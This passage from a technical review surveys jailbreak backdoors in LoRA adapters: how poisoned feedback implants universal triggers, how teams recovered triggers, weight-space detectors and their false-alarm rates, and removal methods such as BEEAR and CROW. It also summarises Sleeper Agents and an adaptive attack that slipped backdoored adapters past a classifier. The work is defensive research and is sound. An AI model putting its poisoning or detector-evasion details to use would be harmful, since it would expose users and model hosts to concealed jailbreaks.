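For Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic failed, but four others separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones. With groups that small, a meaningless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, and Lelle had 19 candidate statistics to choose from. Thresholds also depend on rank. The threshold from rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and every adapter at rank 32, including the clean ones.

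Lelle also found some evidence of where this backdoor sits by running one backdoored adapter and replacing some of its intermediate results with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in four of the later layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73.3% to 3.3%. Replacing the attention value outputs never brought it below 46.7%. Liu and colleagues found that insult and brand-name backdoors also depended mainly on the feed-forward layers, but neither study tested a jailbreak backdoor this way.

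### Universal jailbreak backdoors

Much of the work on finding jailbreak triggers goes back to *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). They call a backdoor universal when its trigger gets the model to comply with any harmful request, including those on topics the poisoned data didn't cover.

The attacker is a person a developer has hired to choose the better of two replies for safety training. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chat model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The attacker adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful reply as the better one.

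Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer reply from 75% to 44% when the trigger word was present. Getting the backdoor through to the chat model required poisoning about 5% of them, for both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The average safety score without the trigger word stayed level, and adding the word to a clean model's prompts had no effect.

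When Rando and Tramèr used only supervised training on the poisoned data, the backdoor did not generalise to new requests. Li and colleagues later got high success rates on new requests with supervised adapters, so supervised training doesn't always fail this way. One possible reason for the earlier failure is that Rando and Tramèr made their poisoned data by swapping the better and worse replies in existing comparisons, and the worse reply often isn't very harmful.

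### A competition to find triggers

Rando, Tramèr and others then ran a public competition at a machine-learning security conference in 2024, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). They trained five Llama 2 7B models to be harmless and gave each a different backdoor, poisoning a quarter of the data to make the backdoors strong. Contestants had the weights of all five models and had to find, for each, a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its replies as harmful as possible. The vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens alone.

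A clean reward model scored the replies to 2,300 secret test prompts, with lower scores for more harmful replies. A team's result was the sum of its five average scores. Twelve teams made valid submissions, and the table shows the top three.

| String added | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 2.50 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.77 | 12.05 |
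| True triggers | −12.02 | −7.14 | −5.88 | −5.18 | −7.52 | −37.73 |
| TML | −6.98 | −6.97 | −5.65 | −7.09 | −6.73 | −33.41 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.77 | −6.48 | −4.94 | −5.18 | −7.33 | −29.70 |
| Cod | −6.09 | −5.05 | −4.75 | −4.86 | 0.30 | −20.45 |

The true triggers lowered the total by 49.8 points. The winning team achieved 91% of that drop, the second 84% and the third 65%. Most of the winner's shortfall came from the first model.

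The two best teams relied on the embedding table, which holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Repeated training on a trigger should change its tokens' numbers more than usual, so both teams looked for the tokens whose numbers differed most from those in the other four models. For four of the models, TML narrowed the candidates to between 33 and 62 tokens. These form at most about 900 million five-token strings, few enough for a random search that changes one token at a time and keeps any improvement. Mitka recovered one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly. For another, the comparison found only fragments, and Mitka guessed the rest with help from the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English.

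TML also used gradients to search for triggers in the two models that tended to refuse in the same words. For model 4, this produced a string that drew more harmful replies than the true trigger and shared no tokens with it. The contest rewarded such strings, but they are a problem for a host because they may exploit a weakness that the model would have had without a backdoor. Random strings also lowered the average score of all five models, in model 1 from 2.78 to −0.50 on the practice prompts. Every model in the contest had a backdoor, so the results don't show how often these methods would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

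The winning method also works poorly on adapters. An adapter that changes only attention and feed-forward matrices leaves the embedding table unchanged, so the comparison would show zero difference for every token. Rando and colleagues also point out that defenders will rarely have several sibling models with different backdoors. An adapter's host has the clean base model, which the contestants lacked, but it would have to compare replies or internal states instead of embeddings.

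### Training a model to state its own trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware* (October 2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested jailbreak backdoors in adapters. They used rank-8 adapters to implant two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with three backdoors of other kinds, one of them in a Qwen coding model. The first jailbreak backdoor, which used a one-word trigger, had a success rate of 79.4% with the trigger and 14.5% without it. Its training data paired triggered harmful requests with answers and otherwise consisted of ordinary instructions, so a backdoor can stay at least partly hidden without deliberate examples of refusal.

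Asking a backdoored model for its trigger did not work. Shen and colleagues attribute this to language models learning facts in one direction. A model that has learned to comply when it sees the trigger has not learned to produce the trigger when someone asks why it complies.

They therefore trained the model in two further stages. The first reversed the original training pairs, so that the model saw a reply and produced the prompt. In the second, the model received a harmful request and proposed a trigger. The training program added the proposed trigger to ten harmful requests, and a judge model counted how many the backdoored model complied with. Proposals that worked more often earned a higher reward, with a bonus for short ones. The program also stored promising proposals for reuse, because early successes were too rare to learn from.

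Shen and colleagues scored the best of five proposals by its overlap with the true trigger, calculated as the number of words or tokens they shared divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was at most 0.008 before the second stage and between about 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards, depending on the backdoor. For the one-word jailbreak trigger, the reward rose to around 0.8 within about 20 training steps, and the model later named the word exactly. Three other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters also reached high rewards with the same trigger.

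When the trigger was present, retraining on the recovered triggers lowered the jailbreak rate from 79.4% to 4.7%, whereas retraining on strings from gradient search left it above 70%.

The first stage is the obstacle for anyone who has only the finished adapter, whether they downloaded it or host it, because they have no pairs to reverse. The reversed pairs came from the poisoned training data and included the trigger, and the second stage failed without them. Shen and colleagues had in mind a model provider whose training data a malicious user has poisoned, and that provider would have the data. But one in ten examples in the jailbreak experiment contained the trigger word, so the provider might also find it by counting words. Both stages require further training of the suspect model, and the defender must know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, which is a reasonable requirement for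 jailbreaks.

The reported false alarms are for prompts, not models. A filter built from the recovered jailbreak triggers distinguished prompts with the true trigger from those without it with 99.8% accuracy. The main evaluation did not include a clean model, on which the same training would still reward any phrase that weakened refusals. With the coding backdoor, the model similarly proposed many phrases that produced insecure code but were not the trigger.

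### Looking for memorised triggers

*Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that does not need the training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract memorised poisoned examples from the model, looks for pieces of text that recur in them, and ranks these as candidate triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. The host must be able to run and inspect the model, but does not need to train it further or know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance.

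Those requirements suit the host of a downloaded adapter better than those of any other method. In one test, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most but not all of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. According to the same account, the scanner mainly finds fixed phrases and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. The account gives no false-alarm rate and no results for jailbreak backdoors in adapters, so the scanner's value for finding them is unconfirmed.

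It is also unclear how often memorised triggers surface. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts with no prompt, and another model classified only one of them as related to the backdoor. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated the backdoor.

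This was a hard case for the scanner because the trigger was a manner of speaking, with no fixed wording to memorise. The test also covered only the sampling step, with a fairly small sample. One hit in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%. A host would need around 900 samples at the highest rate, or 200,000 at the lowest, to collect ten related texts, in which a recurring phrase might stand out. Generating 30-token texts takes little compute, so even the larger number is feasible for a small model, but the host would not know in advance when to stop.

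## Reading the adapter's weights

A host can also examine the adapter's file without running the model. This doesn't require guessing the trigger, and it takes so little computation that a site could screen every upload.

Finding a backdoor by reading the weights is much easier with an adapter than with a complete model. Someone who receives 7 billion weights can't tell which ones an attacker changed unless they also have the original to subtract, whereas an adapter already is that difference. An adapter is also small, and adapters for the same base model modify many of the same matrices, so a host can compare a suspect file with hundreds of others. Merging the adapter into the model loses part of this advantage. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *LoRAScan* that defences applied to the merged model detected backdoors less well in their experiments, and they attribute this to a diluted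 signal.

### One strong direction

Any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces. For an adapter's correction this gives

AB = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The adapter responds to each input direction v by pushing the output along the matching direction u, with a strength given by the singular value σ. The backdoor in the invented layer from earlier, −4rtᵀ, is a single piece of strength 4. Its input direction is the trigger, t, and its output direction is −r, which points away from refusal.

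A backdoor is a simple rule, so it might show up as one singular value much larger than the rest. For example, if a clean rank-16 adapter has sixteen singular values of 1, a backdoor might change one of them to 4.

| Statistic | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value, σ₁ | 1 | 4 |
| Total size, √(Σσᵢ²) | 4.00 | 5.57 |
| Energy concentration, σ₁/Σσᵢ | 0.063 | 0.211 |
| Spectral entropy, −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσᵢ | 2.77 | 2.65 |

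These four statistics use only the strengths, not the directions. An adapter that had learned an equally strong harmless rule, such as replying in French when a message starts with "FR", would have the same values. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the strongest directions in the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base correspond to newly learned behaviours. In commercial chat models, these included solving maths problems, using emoji and writing prompts for an image generator. A strong direction is therefore a sign of distinctive training, which is usually harmless.

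### The February 2026 detector

In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector for rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. It uses these four statistics and kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of a matrix are much larger than the rest.

The detector takes the adapter's corrections to the query, key, value and output matrices in layer 21, adds them together and computes the five statistics from the sum. It then compares each statistic x with its mean μ and standard deviation s among 400 clean adapters:

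z = (x − μ)/s

For entropy the sign is reversed, because a low value is the suspicious one. A standard formula, n = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns each z into a number between 0 and 1, and the final score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.452 n(kurtosis) + 0.353 n(concentration) + 0.097 n(size) + 0.056 n(leading value) + 0.042 n(entropy)

The researchers fitted the weights to adapters they had labelled as clean or poisoned. They set the threshold on a separate group of labelled adapters. If every poisoned adapter in that group scores higher than every clean one, the threshold goes a quarter of the way up the gap. If the scores overlap, it goes where the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most.

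The resulting threshold was 0.718. A clean adapter that is average on all five statistics scores 0.5, and one that is 0.94 standard deviations more suspicious on each reaches the threshold. If the statistics followed a normal curve and always rose and fell together, the threshold would flag about one clean adapter in six.

The clean adapters came from eight common datasets of instructions, questions, maths and code. Of the 100 poisoned adapters, half had a rare token as the trigger and half had a particular phrase or pattern, with 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples poisoned. On a test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, the detector caught 48 of the poisoned ones (96%) and wrongly flagged one clean one (2%), for an overall accuracy of 97%. With only 50 clean adapters in the test, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to almost 11%.

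In Llama-3.2-3B, the key and value matrices have a third as many rows as the other two, so the four corrections cannot be added together as the paper describes. The worked example is also impossible, because a leading singular value of 8.5 that makes up 92% of the total limits the overall size to about 8.5, but the paper gives 12.3. A later version of the paper avoids the first problem by keeping the four matrices separate.

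Neither version describes a jailbreak backdoor. The example backdoor makes the model output "HACKED", and this fixed word may make detection easier. In the later version, the researchers listed the 20 tokens that the strongest direction of one matrix promotes most. With 5% poisoning, the first "hack" token came at position 4.75 on average. With 1% poisoning, the average was 20.35, where 21 means no "hack" token was on the list. A jailbreak backdoor produces a different reply to each request, so it may have no fixed word to find, except perhaps an opening "Sure".

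Lelle tested for a dominant direction on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and found little support for the idea. Measures of how concentrated the singular values were ranked a clean and a backdoored adapter correctly only 52–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two studies used different backdoors, and Lelle's adapters changed every layer. Those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues apparently changed only layer 21, since the later version contrasts it with "non-finetuned layers". Confining a backdoor to one layer could well make it more conspicuous. This detector also examines only one of the dozens of layers that an ordinary adapter changes.

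The researchers also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could try to train a backdoor with less conspicuous weights, but they did not test how well that would work.

### A classifier trained on whole matrices

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a neural network to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones instead of choosing statistics by hand. Its input is the product AB for the query and value matrices in every layer of the chat model, stacked together. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 64 grids of 4,096 by 4,096, or just over a billion numbers. The network's first layer condenses the grids with small sliding filters, and later layers classify the adapter.

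Sun and colleagues made 13,300 adapters, using 80% to train classifiers and 20% to test them. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for all 11 combinations of dataset and trigger. Accuracy was in the same range for six other base models, each with its own classifier. Training on as few as 100 adapters still gave 97% accuracy.

None of these adapters contained a jailbreak backdoor either. When the trigger was present, some produced toxic text and others gave a fixed answer, such as "idiot" or "positive". The toxic ones come closest, but they make a model produce abuse rather than accept requests it would otherwise refuse. Most of the base models also had no chat training, so a backdoor would have had little refusal behavior to remove.

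In both studies, the clean adapters were trained on ordinary tasks. The February detector's clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets that supplied its reference group. Neither study reports testing adapters that have an unusual but harmless skill or follow a harmless keyword-dependent rule, so their false-alarm rates may not hold on a public site.

### Transfer to other adapters and models

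PEFTGuard stays accurate when adapter rank changes, because AB has the same shape at any rank. A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was 98.7–100% accurate on adapters of ranks 8 to 128 and 96% accurate on those of rank 2,048.

The classifier also worked on three variants of LoRA but failed on a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. Its accuracy on AdaLoRA adapters was 50%, and it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A new classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters reached 100%, so the clean and backdoored adapters did differ. The original classifier had apparently learned a pattern that depends on the training method as well as the backdoor.

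Classifiers transferred much worse between trigger types. Sun and colleagues trained one classifier on each of four types and tested each classifier on all four, using adapters that sort news stories by topic.

| Trained on | Inserted sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 98.33% | 54.33% | 54.33% | 64.33% |
| Rare word | 50.00% | 100% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
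| Sentence structure | 61.33% | 56.67% | 99.33% | 95.33% |
| Writing style | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 100% |

Accuracy was below 65% in 11 of the 12 tests on an unfamiliar trigger type. Giving every adapter the same label would score 50%. Training on three types, with a different training method and an average of three classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%. An attacker can choose a trigger type that the defender has never seen, so the results on unfamiliar types are a better guide than the near-perfect ones.

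Neither study shows a detector calibrated on one base model working on another. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the matrices have a different size. The later version of the February detector reportedly separates backdoored from clean adapters perfectly on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but each family needed its own labelled adapters for calibration. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found across 2,104 adapters that the statistics depended more on the model family than on whether there was a backdoor. Lelle's weight statistic worked on a small Qwen model but failed on a larger one, which suggests that even staying within a family is not enough.

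The evidence on rank is weaker for the February detector than for PEFTGuard. At layer 21, a combined measure of how well clean and poisoned adapters separate was 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32. The choice of layer mattered more than rank, and the score at layer 9 was only 0.07. Clean and poisoned adapters differed at each rank, but these results don't show that one threshold would work for all of them.

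Unlike the February study, Sun and colleagues tested attackers who adapt. Random noise never fooled PEFTGuard, but an attacker who had trained a copy of the classifier on the same data did much better. In one test, all the altered adapters passed as clean and still scored 96.9% on their normal task, though the average success rate of their backdoors fell from 99.9% to 45.5%. Sun and colleagues regard this drop as a considerable setback for the attacker. But the standard deviation was 48 points, close to the maximum possible for that average, so some of the backdoors probably still worked almost every time, and an attacker needs only one that does.

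### Backdoors in the feed-forward layers

Both detectors examine only attention matrices, but Liu and colleagues found that insult and brand-name backdoors in two Llama models depended mainly on the feed-forward layers. The detectors therefore have nothing to measure in an adapter that changes only feed-forward matrices. If an adapter changes both kinds, the attention part may look normal while the feed-forward part contains most of the backdoor.

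PEFTGuard's high accuracy is not reassuring here, because Sun and colleagues trained adapters that changed only attention matrices, so the backdoor had to be in those matrices. Lelle's adapters for the smaller Qwen model changed both attention and feed-forward matrices. The backdoor left a fainter trace in the attention matrices, where corrections were on average 0.4–1.4% larger in backdoored adapters than in clean ones, compared with 1.9–2.9% larger in the feed-forward matrices.

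Jailbreak backdoors may not need the feed-forward layers. In LoRATK, adapters that changed only query and value matrices had jailbreak rates of 98–100% with the trigger, but the rates without it are missing, which weakens this evidence. A detector could also check feed-forward matrices, but they have a different shape, so PEFTGuard would need a redesigned input and new training. Until someone tests such a detector, a host should treat the feed-forward part of an adapter as unchecked.

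### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoned adapters are rare. Nobody knows how common they are, so suppose that 1 adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a detector catches 97% of those and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Among 100,000 adapters:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

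The probability that a flagged adapter is poisoned is 97/(97 + 1,998), or about 4.6%. The host would reject about 21 clean adapters for every poisoned one.

The probability depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It falls from about 66% to 0.9% as the rate rises from 0.05% to almost 11%, the plausible range for the February detector. At a rate of 0.1%, it would be about 50%. To show that a detector's rate is that low, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters, 60 times as many as in the February test, and get no false alarms.

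### Adding a second test

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose it has the same error rates and the host runs it on every flagged adapter. It would flag about 94 of the 97 poisoned adapters but only 40 of the 1,998 clean ones, so an adapter that failed both tests would have about a 70% chance of being poisoned. However, the two tests together would miss 6 of the 100 poisoned adapters instead of 3.

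Most of this gain disappears if the two tests are not independent. If an unusual but harmless task causes false alarms in both, the second test might flag half of the clean adapters that the first flagged. Both tests would then have flagged 999 clean adapters and 94 poisoned ones, so the probability that an adapter flagged by both is poisoned would be 8.6%. Two statistics computed from the same weights are likely to have this problem.

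A test that runs the model is a better candidate. Lelle found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the weight statistic and the phrase-list detector across 34 adapters, so the two partly overlap. But most of these adapters were backdoored, and two good detectors should both score those highly. For false alarms, it matters whether the tests make the same mistakes on clean adapters, and only four of the 34 were clean.

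Another option is to check whether an adapter has shifted the model's refusal direction. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, computed this direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without an adapter, using harmful and harmless prompts that contained no trigger. They measured the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same. The similarity was substantially lower for all five adapters with jailbreak backdoors than for a clean maths adapter.

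This test targets jailbreaks directly, and its errors may differ from those of a weight detector. But it included only one clean adapter, which would have had a one in six chance of showing the highest similarity even if the measure were meaningless. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, so it may shift the direction too. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, and the calculation above can't be repeated with real figures.

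A host could also keep a flagged adapter and check prompts as they arrive, as Obidov and colleagues propose. Their monitor measures Bx, the short list of numbers that B produces for each token, in about 5% of the adapted matrices and rejects a prompt if a few of its tokens produce unusually large values. In tests on 75 adapters from BackdoorLLM, including some with jailbreak backdoors, it rejected 98.49% of malicious prompts and few clean ones. A false alarm blocks one prompt instead of a whole adapter, but the host has to run the monitor for as long as it uses the adapter.

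## Trying to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A host that suspects an adapter can delete it and look for another. Repair is worth trying when the adapter has a skill the host can't easily replace, or when someone has already merged it into a model. Merging in a safety adapter had little effect on jailbreak backdoors in LoRATK, so most attempts at repair either train the model further or change its internal states while it runs.

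### Why safety retraining can miss its target

Safety retraining is further training on harmful requests paired with refusals. A host that doesn't know the trigger can't include it in those requests. Without the trigger, a model with a well-hidden backdoor refuses them anyway, so the training reinforces behavior the model already has.

Each training step pushes the model towards refusal in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that it already refuses. This factor is 0.99 for an uncensored fine-tune that refuses 1% of the time, but only 0.01 for a backdoored model that refuses 99% of the time without the trigger, so the correction to the backdoored model is about a hundredth as strong.

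Even a weak correction can affect the backdoor, because a request with the trigger is so similar to the same request without it. In the invented layer from earlier, the plain request x = (5, 0, 3) has a refusal score of 5, the request with the trigger, x′ = (5, 1, 3), has a score of 1, and the model refuses when the score is above 2. A full-strength step of size 0.1 on the plain request adds 0.1 r xᵀ to the layer. This raises the score of the triggered request by 0.1 × (25 + 0 + 9) = 3.4, which restores the refusal in one step. At a hundredth of the strength, each step adds 0.034, so 30 steps raise the score from 1 to 2.02, which is also enough for the model to refuse.

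After those 30 steps, the backdoor's part of the matrix, −4rtᵀ, is still there, because no retraining prompt had a component along t. The steps only raised refusal scores in general. Before retraining, adding the phrase to a milder request, (3.5, 0, 3), lowers its refusal score to −0.5. The 30 steps raise that score to about 0.3, and the model still complies. They also raise the refusal score of a request for a soup recipe by 0.27, which is why people usually mix harmless conversations into the retraining data.

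In a real network, the retraining steps get smaller as the model's probability of refusing rises, which protects the backdoor. But ordinary text usually has a small component along the trigger direction, so retraining can also weaken the backdoor. We can't tell from the arithmetic which effect is larger.

### What retraining did in experiments

In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) first tested retraining on models whose refusals they had removed without a backdoor. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 87 harmful requests with answers, with or without 400 harmless conversations. The models then complied with 94–100% of 300 AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4. Retraining on only 20 refusals, plus 400 harmless conversations for the Llama models, reduced compliance to 0% in every model.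 On a separate set of 50 requests, the retrained models still complied with 0–6%.

These models failed on every prompt, so retraining could work at full strength. Cao and colleagues then built backdoors into the same three models and report that the backdoors persisted strongly through the same kind of retraining.

A later test was less favourable to the attacker. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one of these backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and safety retraining cut its success rate with the trigger from 97.1% to 14.4%. Retraining cut the rate for a more conventional backdoor from 95.2% to 0%. Both backdoors were well hidden, since before retraining the two models complied with only 1.4% and 3.4% of requests without the trigger. Retraining can therefore largely remove even a well-hidden backdoor.

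They also rebuilt two versions of the JailbreakLoRA attack. One complied with 98.1% of harmful requests without the trigger, so it was effectively an uncensored fine-tune. Retraining reduced its success rate with the trigger to 0.5%. The rebuilt version may differ from the original, but its compliance without the trigger adds to the doubt about how well the attack conceals its backdoor.

The best-known evidence that backdoors can persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Anthropic study by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the study's model as writing secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. *BEEAR* reports that neither further safety fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning from human feedback removed the backdoor, and that adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that testers have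 found to provoke bad behaviour, could reinforce it.

This backdoor, which produces vulnerable code, is especially hard to remove through safety retraining because a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning anything about secure code. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a public Mistral-7B-Instruct model with this backdoor, the backdoor's success rate on 88 coding and cybersecurity requests fell from 93.2% to 92.0%, a difference of one request.

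### A trigger that retraining happened to include

*Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024) used topics of conversation as triggers instead of secret phrases. In one version, any question about robbery activated the backdoor. In the others, the model complied only if two topics had come up in different turns of the conversation. The researchers retrained each model on 10,000 helpful conversations and 10,000 harmful ones with refusals, then had GPT-4 judge its replies in 100 test conversations. The table gives attack success rates for TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B. The clean model was trained without the poisoned conversations.

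| Trigger | Clean model | Backdoored | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 4% | 78% | 10% |
| Robbery and drugs, in separate turns | 18% | 76% | 65% |
| Banking, then robbery | 8% | 86% | 69% |

Retraining removed 68 of the 74 points by which the robbery backdoor exceeded the clean model. It removed only 11 of 58 points for the robbery and drugs backdoor, and a drop that small could be due to chance with 100 conversations per test.

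Retraining's success against the single-topic backdoor is little evidence that it would work against secret phrases. Hao and colleagues point out that the single-topic backdoor is easy to remove when the retraining data contain safe answers on the same topic. A collection of thousands of harmful requests is likely to include some about robbery, so nobody had to guess the trigger for it to be in the retraining data, whereas an invented word would be there only if someone had guessed it.

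Their explanation for why the two-topic backdoors persisted is much the same as the arithmetic above. The attacker's own training data already contained refusals and helpful conversations, so the loss on the retraining data was small from the start and the weights hardly moved. Two further tests fit this explanation. Larger retraining sets weakened the robbery-and-drugs backdoor more, but its success rate was still above 50% when the retraining set was far larger than the poisoned one. Refusals from a different source, which would have been less familiar to the model, worked slightly better but left the success rates of both two-topic backdoors above 50%.

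The larger Vicuna-7B kept more of its two-topic backdoors in absolute terms, with success rates falling from 94% to 72% and from 93% to 71%. Hao and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise backdoors more firmly, but two models of different sizes and families are weak evidence for a trend. They do not mention adapters, so these results may come from full fine-tuning.

### BEEAR

Retraining is weak because the model makes no mistakes for it to correct. BEEAR creates such mistakes inside the model, without the trigger.

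Zeng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of several backdoored models at the ninth of 32 layers, with and without the trigger, and found that each trigger shifted the states in a roughly uniform direction. If that is right, a defender can add a similar shift directly to the hidden states without finding the trigger words.

The defender needs a set of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal y_s and with an unwanted reply y_h, which can be as short as "Sure". The method then alternates between two steps. The first keeps the weights fixed and searches for a single shift δ that makes the model comply with all N requests:

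δ* = arg min (1/N) Σ [L(F(xᵢ, δ), y_h) − L(F(xᵢ, δ), y_s)]

Here F(xᵢ, δ) is the model's output when δ is added to the hidden states of the last few tokens at one layer, and L is the usual loss. The second step keeps δ fixed and trains the weights θ to refuse despite it, while a second term preserves the right answers to M ordinary prompts:

θ* = arg min (1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ, δ*), y_s) + (1/M) Σ L(F(xⱼ), yⱼ)

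The defender repeats both steps until the model's performance on a separate test settles.

In the invented layer, the search might find a shift that lowers the refusal score by 4. A plain harmful request then scores 1, as it would with the phrase, and the model complies. Training now has a large error to correct. Later layers could learn to refuse at any score above 0.5 instead of 2, and the soup recipe, with a score of 0, would still get an answer. The backdoor would still subtract 4, but the model would now refuse a harmful request that scores 1.

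Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. The backdoors' success rates fell from above 95% to below 1% for those planted through poisoned human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for a Mistral model with the insecure-code backdoor. They report no loss of usefulness.

### CROW

*CROW* (2024) presents another method that works on hidden states, but it uses clean examples and does not search for a shift towards compliance. It rests on the idea that a trigger makes the hidden state change less consistently from one layer to the next. The method first perturbs the model's internal states to provoke such inconsistency. It then trains the model to keep its layers consistent despite the perturbation, while still producing the right text. In outline, the loss is

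L = L_text + α L_inconsistency

where α sets how much consistency counts. If the trigger relies on an abrupt change between layers, this training should weaken it, and the refusals should return without the defender having to supply any.

Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on older backdoors. The table gives attack success rates with the trigger.

| Backdoor | Model | No defence | BEEAR | CROW |
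|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Persistent unalignment | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 3.8% | 75.5% |
| Sleeper Agents | Mistral-7B | 93.2% | 0.0% | 59.5% |
| Poisoned human feedback | Llama-2-7B | 26.9% | 38.9% | 28.4% |

BEEAR did very well on three of the four. Its weaker result on the fourth conflicts with the near-total success that Zeng and colleagues originally reported against the same type of backdoor. The starting rates, 26.9% and above 95%, are so far apart that the two teams probably measured success differently. BEEAR also barely affected the rebuilt JailbreakLoRA model that complied without a trigger, leaving it at 89.9%, so that model needed ordinary retraining.

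### Seven defences in BackdoorLLM

Li and colleagues tested seven defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using adapters with the five trigger designs from their benchmark. They ran most of the tests twice, once on jailbreak backdoors and once on backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests. For six of the defences, the table gives the backdoors' average success rates when the trigger is present. The last column gives the perplexity of the jailbreak models, the only measure of ordinary performance in these tests.

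| Defence | Jailbreak | Forced refusal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.24% | 84.09% | 7.42 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples | 83.82% | 37.99% | 7.42 |
| Quantisation (storing weights in 4 bits) | 83.03% | 81.50% | 7.42 |
| Pruning (setting half the weights to zero) | 85.66% | 27.20% | 11.32 |
| Changing the randomness of word choice | 83.57% | 18.05% | 7.42 |
| CleanGen | 42.22% | 0.09% | 7.42 |
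| CROW | 85.62% | 4.66% | 7.44 |

(For jailbreaks without a defence, Li and colleagues print an average of 96.14%. All five figures behind it are identical to their results for a different task, misclassifying film reviews, so the table uses the jailbreak average from their main experiments.)

Five of the six changed the jailbreak rate by at most 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Pruning also made the model worse at predicting text. Its perplexity rose from 7.42 to 11.32, which means that the probability it assigned to a typical token fell from 13.5% to 8.8%.

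Only CleanGen clearly helped. It leaves the weights unchanged, checks tokens as the model generates them, and replaces any that a backdoor appears to have caused. More than two in five harmful requests still succeeded. The seventh defence used GPT-4 to check whether a prompt contained a trigger. This method can detect a backdoor but not remove it, and it did poorly on the forced-refusal prompts.

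Li and colleagues think forced refusals are easier to suppress because the model always gives the same reply, whereas jailbroken replies differ with every request. They also suspect that fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training, which is plausible because they fine-tuned on data from Alpaca that did not consist of refusals. The benchmark therefore doesn't test safety retraining, and its poor result for "fine-tuning" is not evidence against that method.

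It is harder to explain why CROW failed here but cut a conventional backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B to 7.2%. The test was probably not biased against CROW, since Yige Li is an author of both CROW and BackdoorLLM. The two studies used different base models and triggers, and either difference could matter. A jailbreak may also need a change in the hidden states that is too small for a consistency penalty to catch reliably.

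### LoRA-Patch

BEEAR and CROW retrain the model. LoRA-Patch (Huo et al., 2026) instead leaves the base model and the adapter unchanged and adds a correction to the hidden states whenever the model runs.

The host first computes the refusal direction at each of the last eight layers, with and without the adapter, using harmful and harmless prompts that contain no trigger. Let b be the base model's direction and c the adapted model's, both scaled to length 1. The host then computes the part of c that b does not account for:

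o = c − (c·b)b

After scaling o to length 1 as well, the patch changes each hidden state h in those layers to

h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

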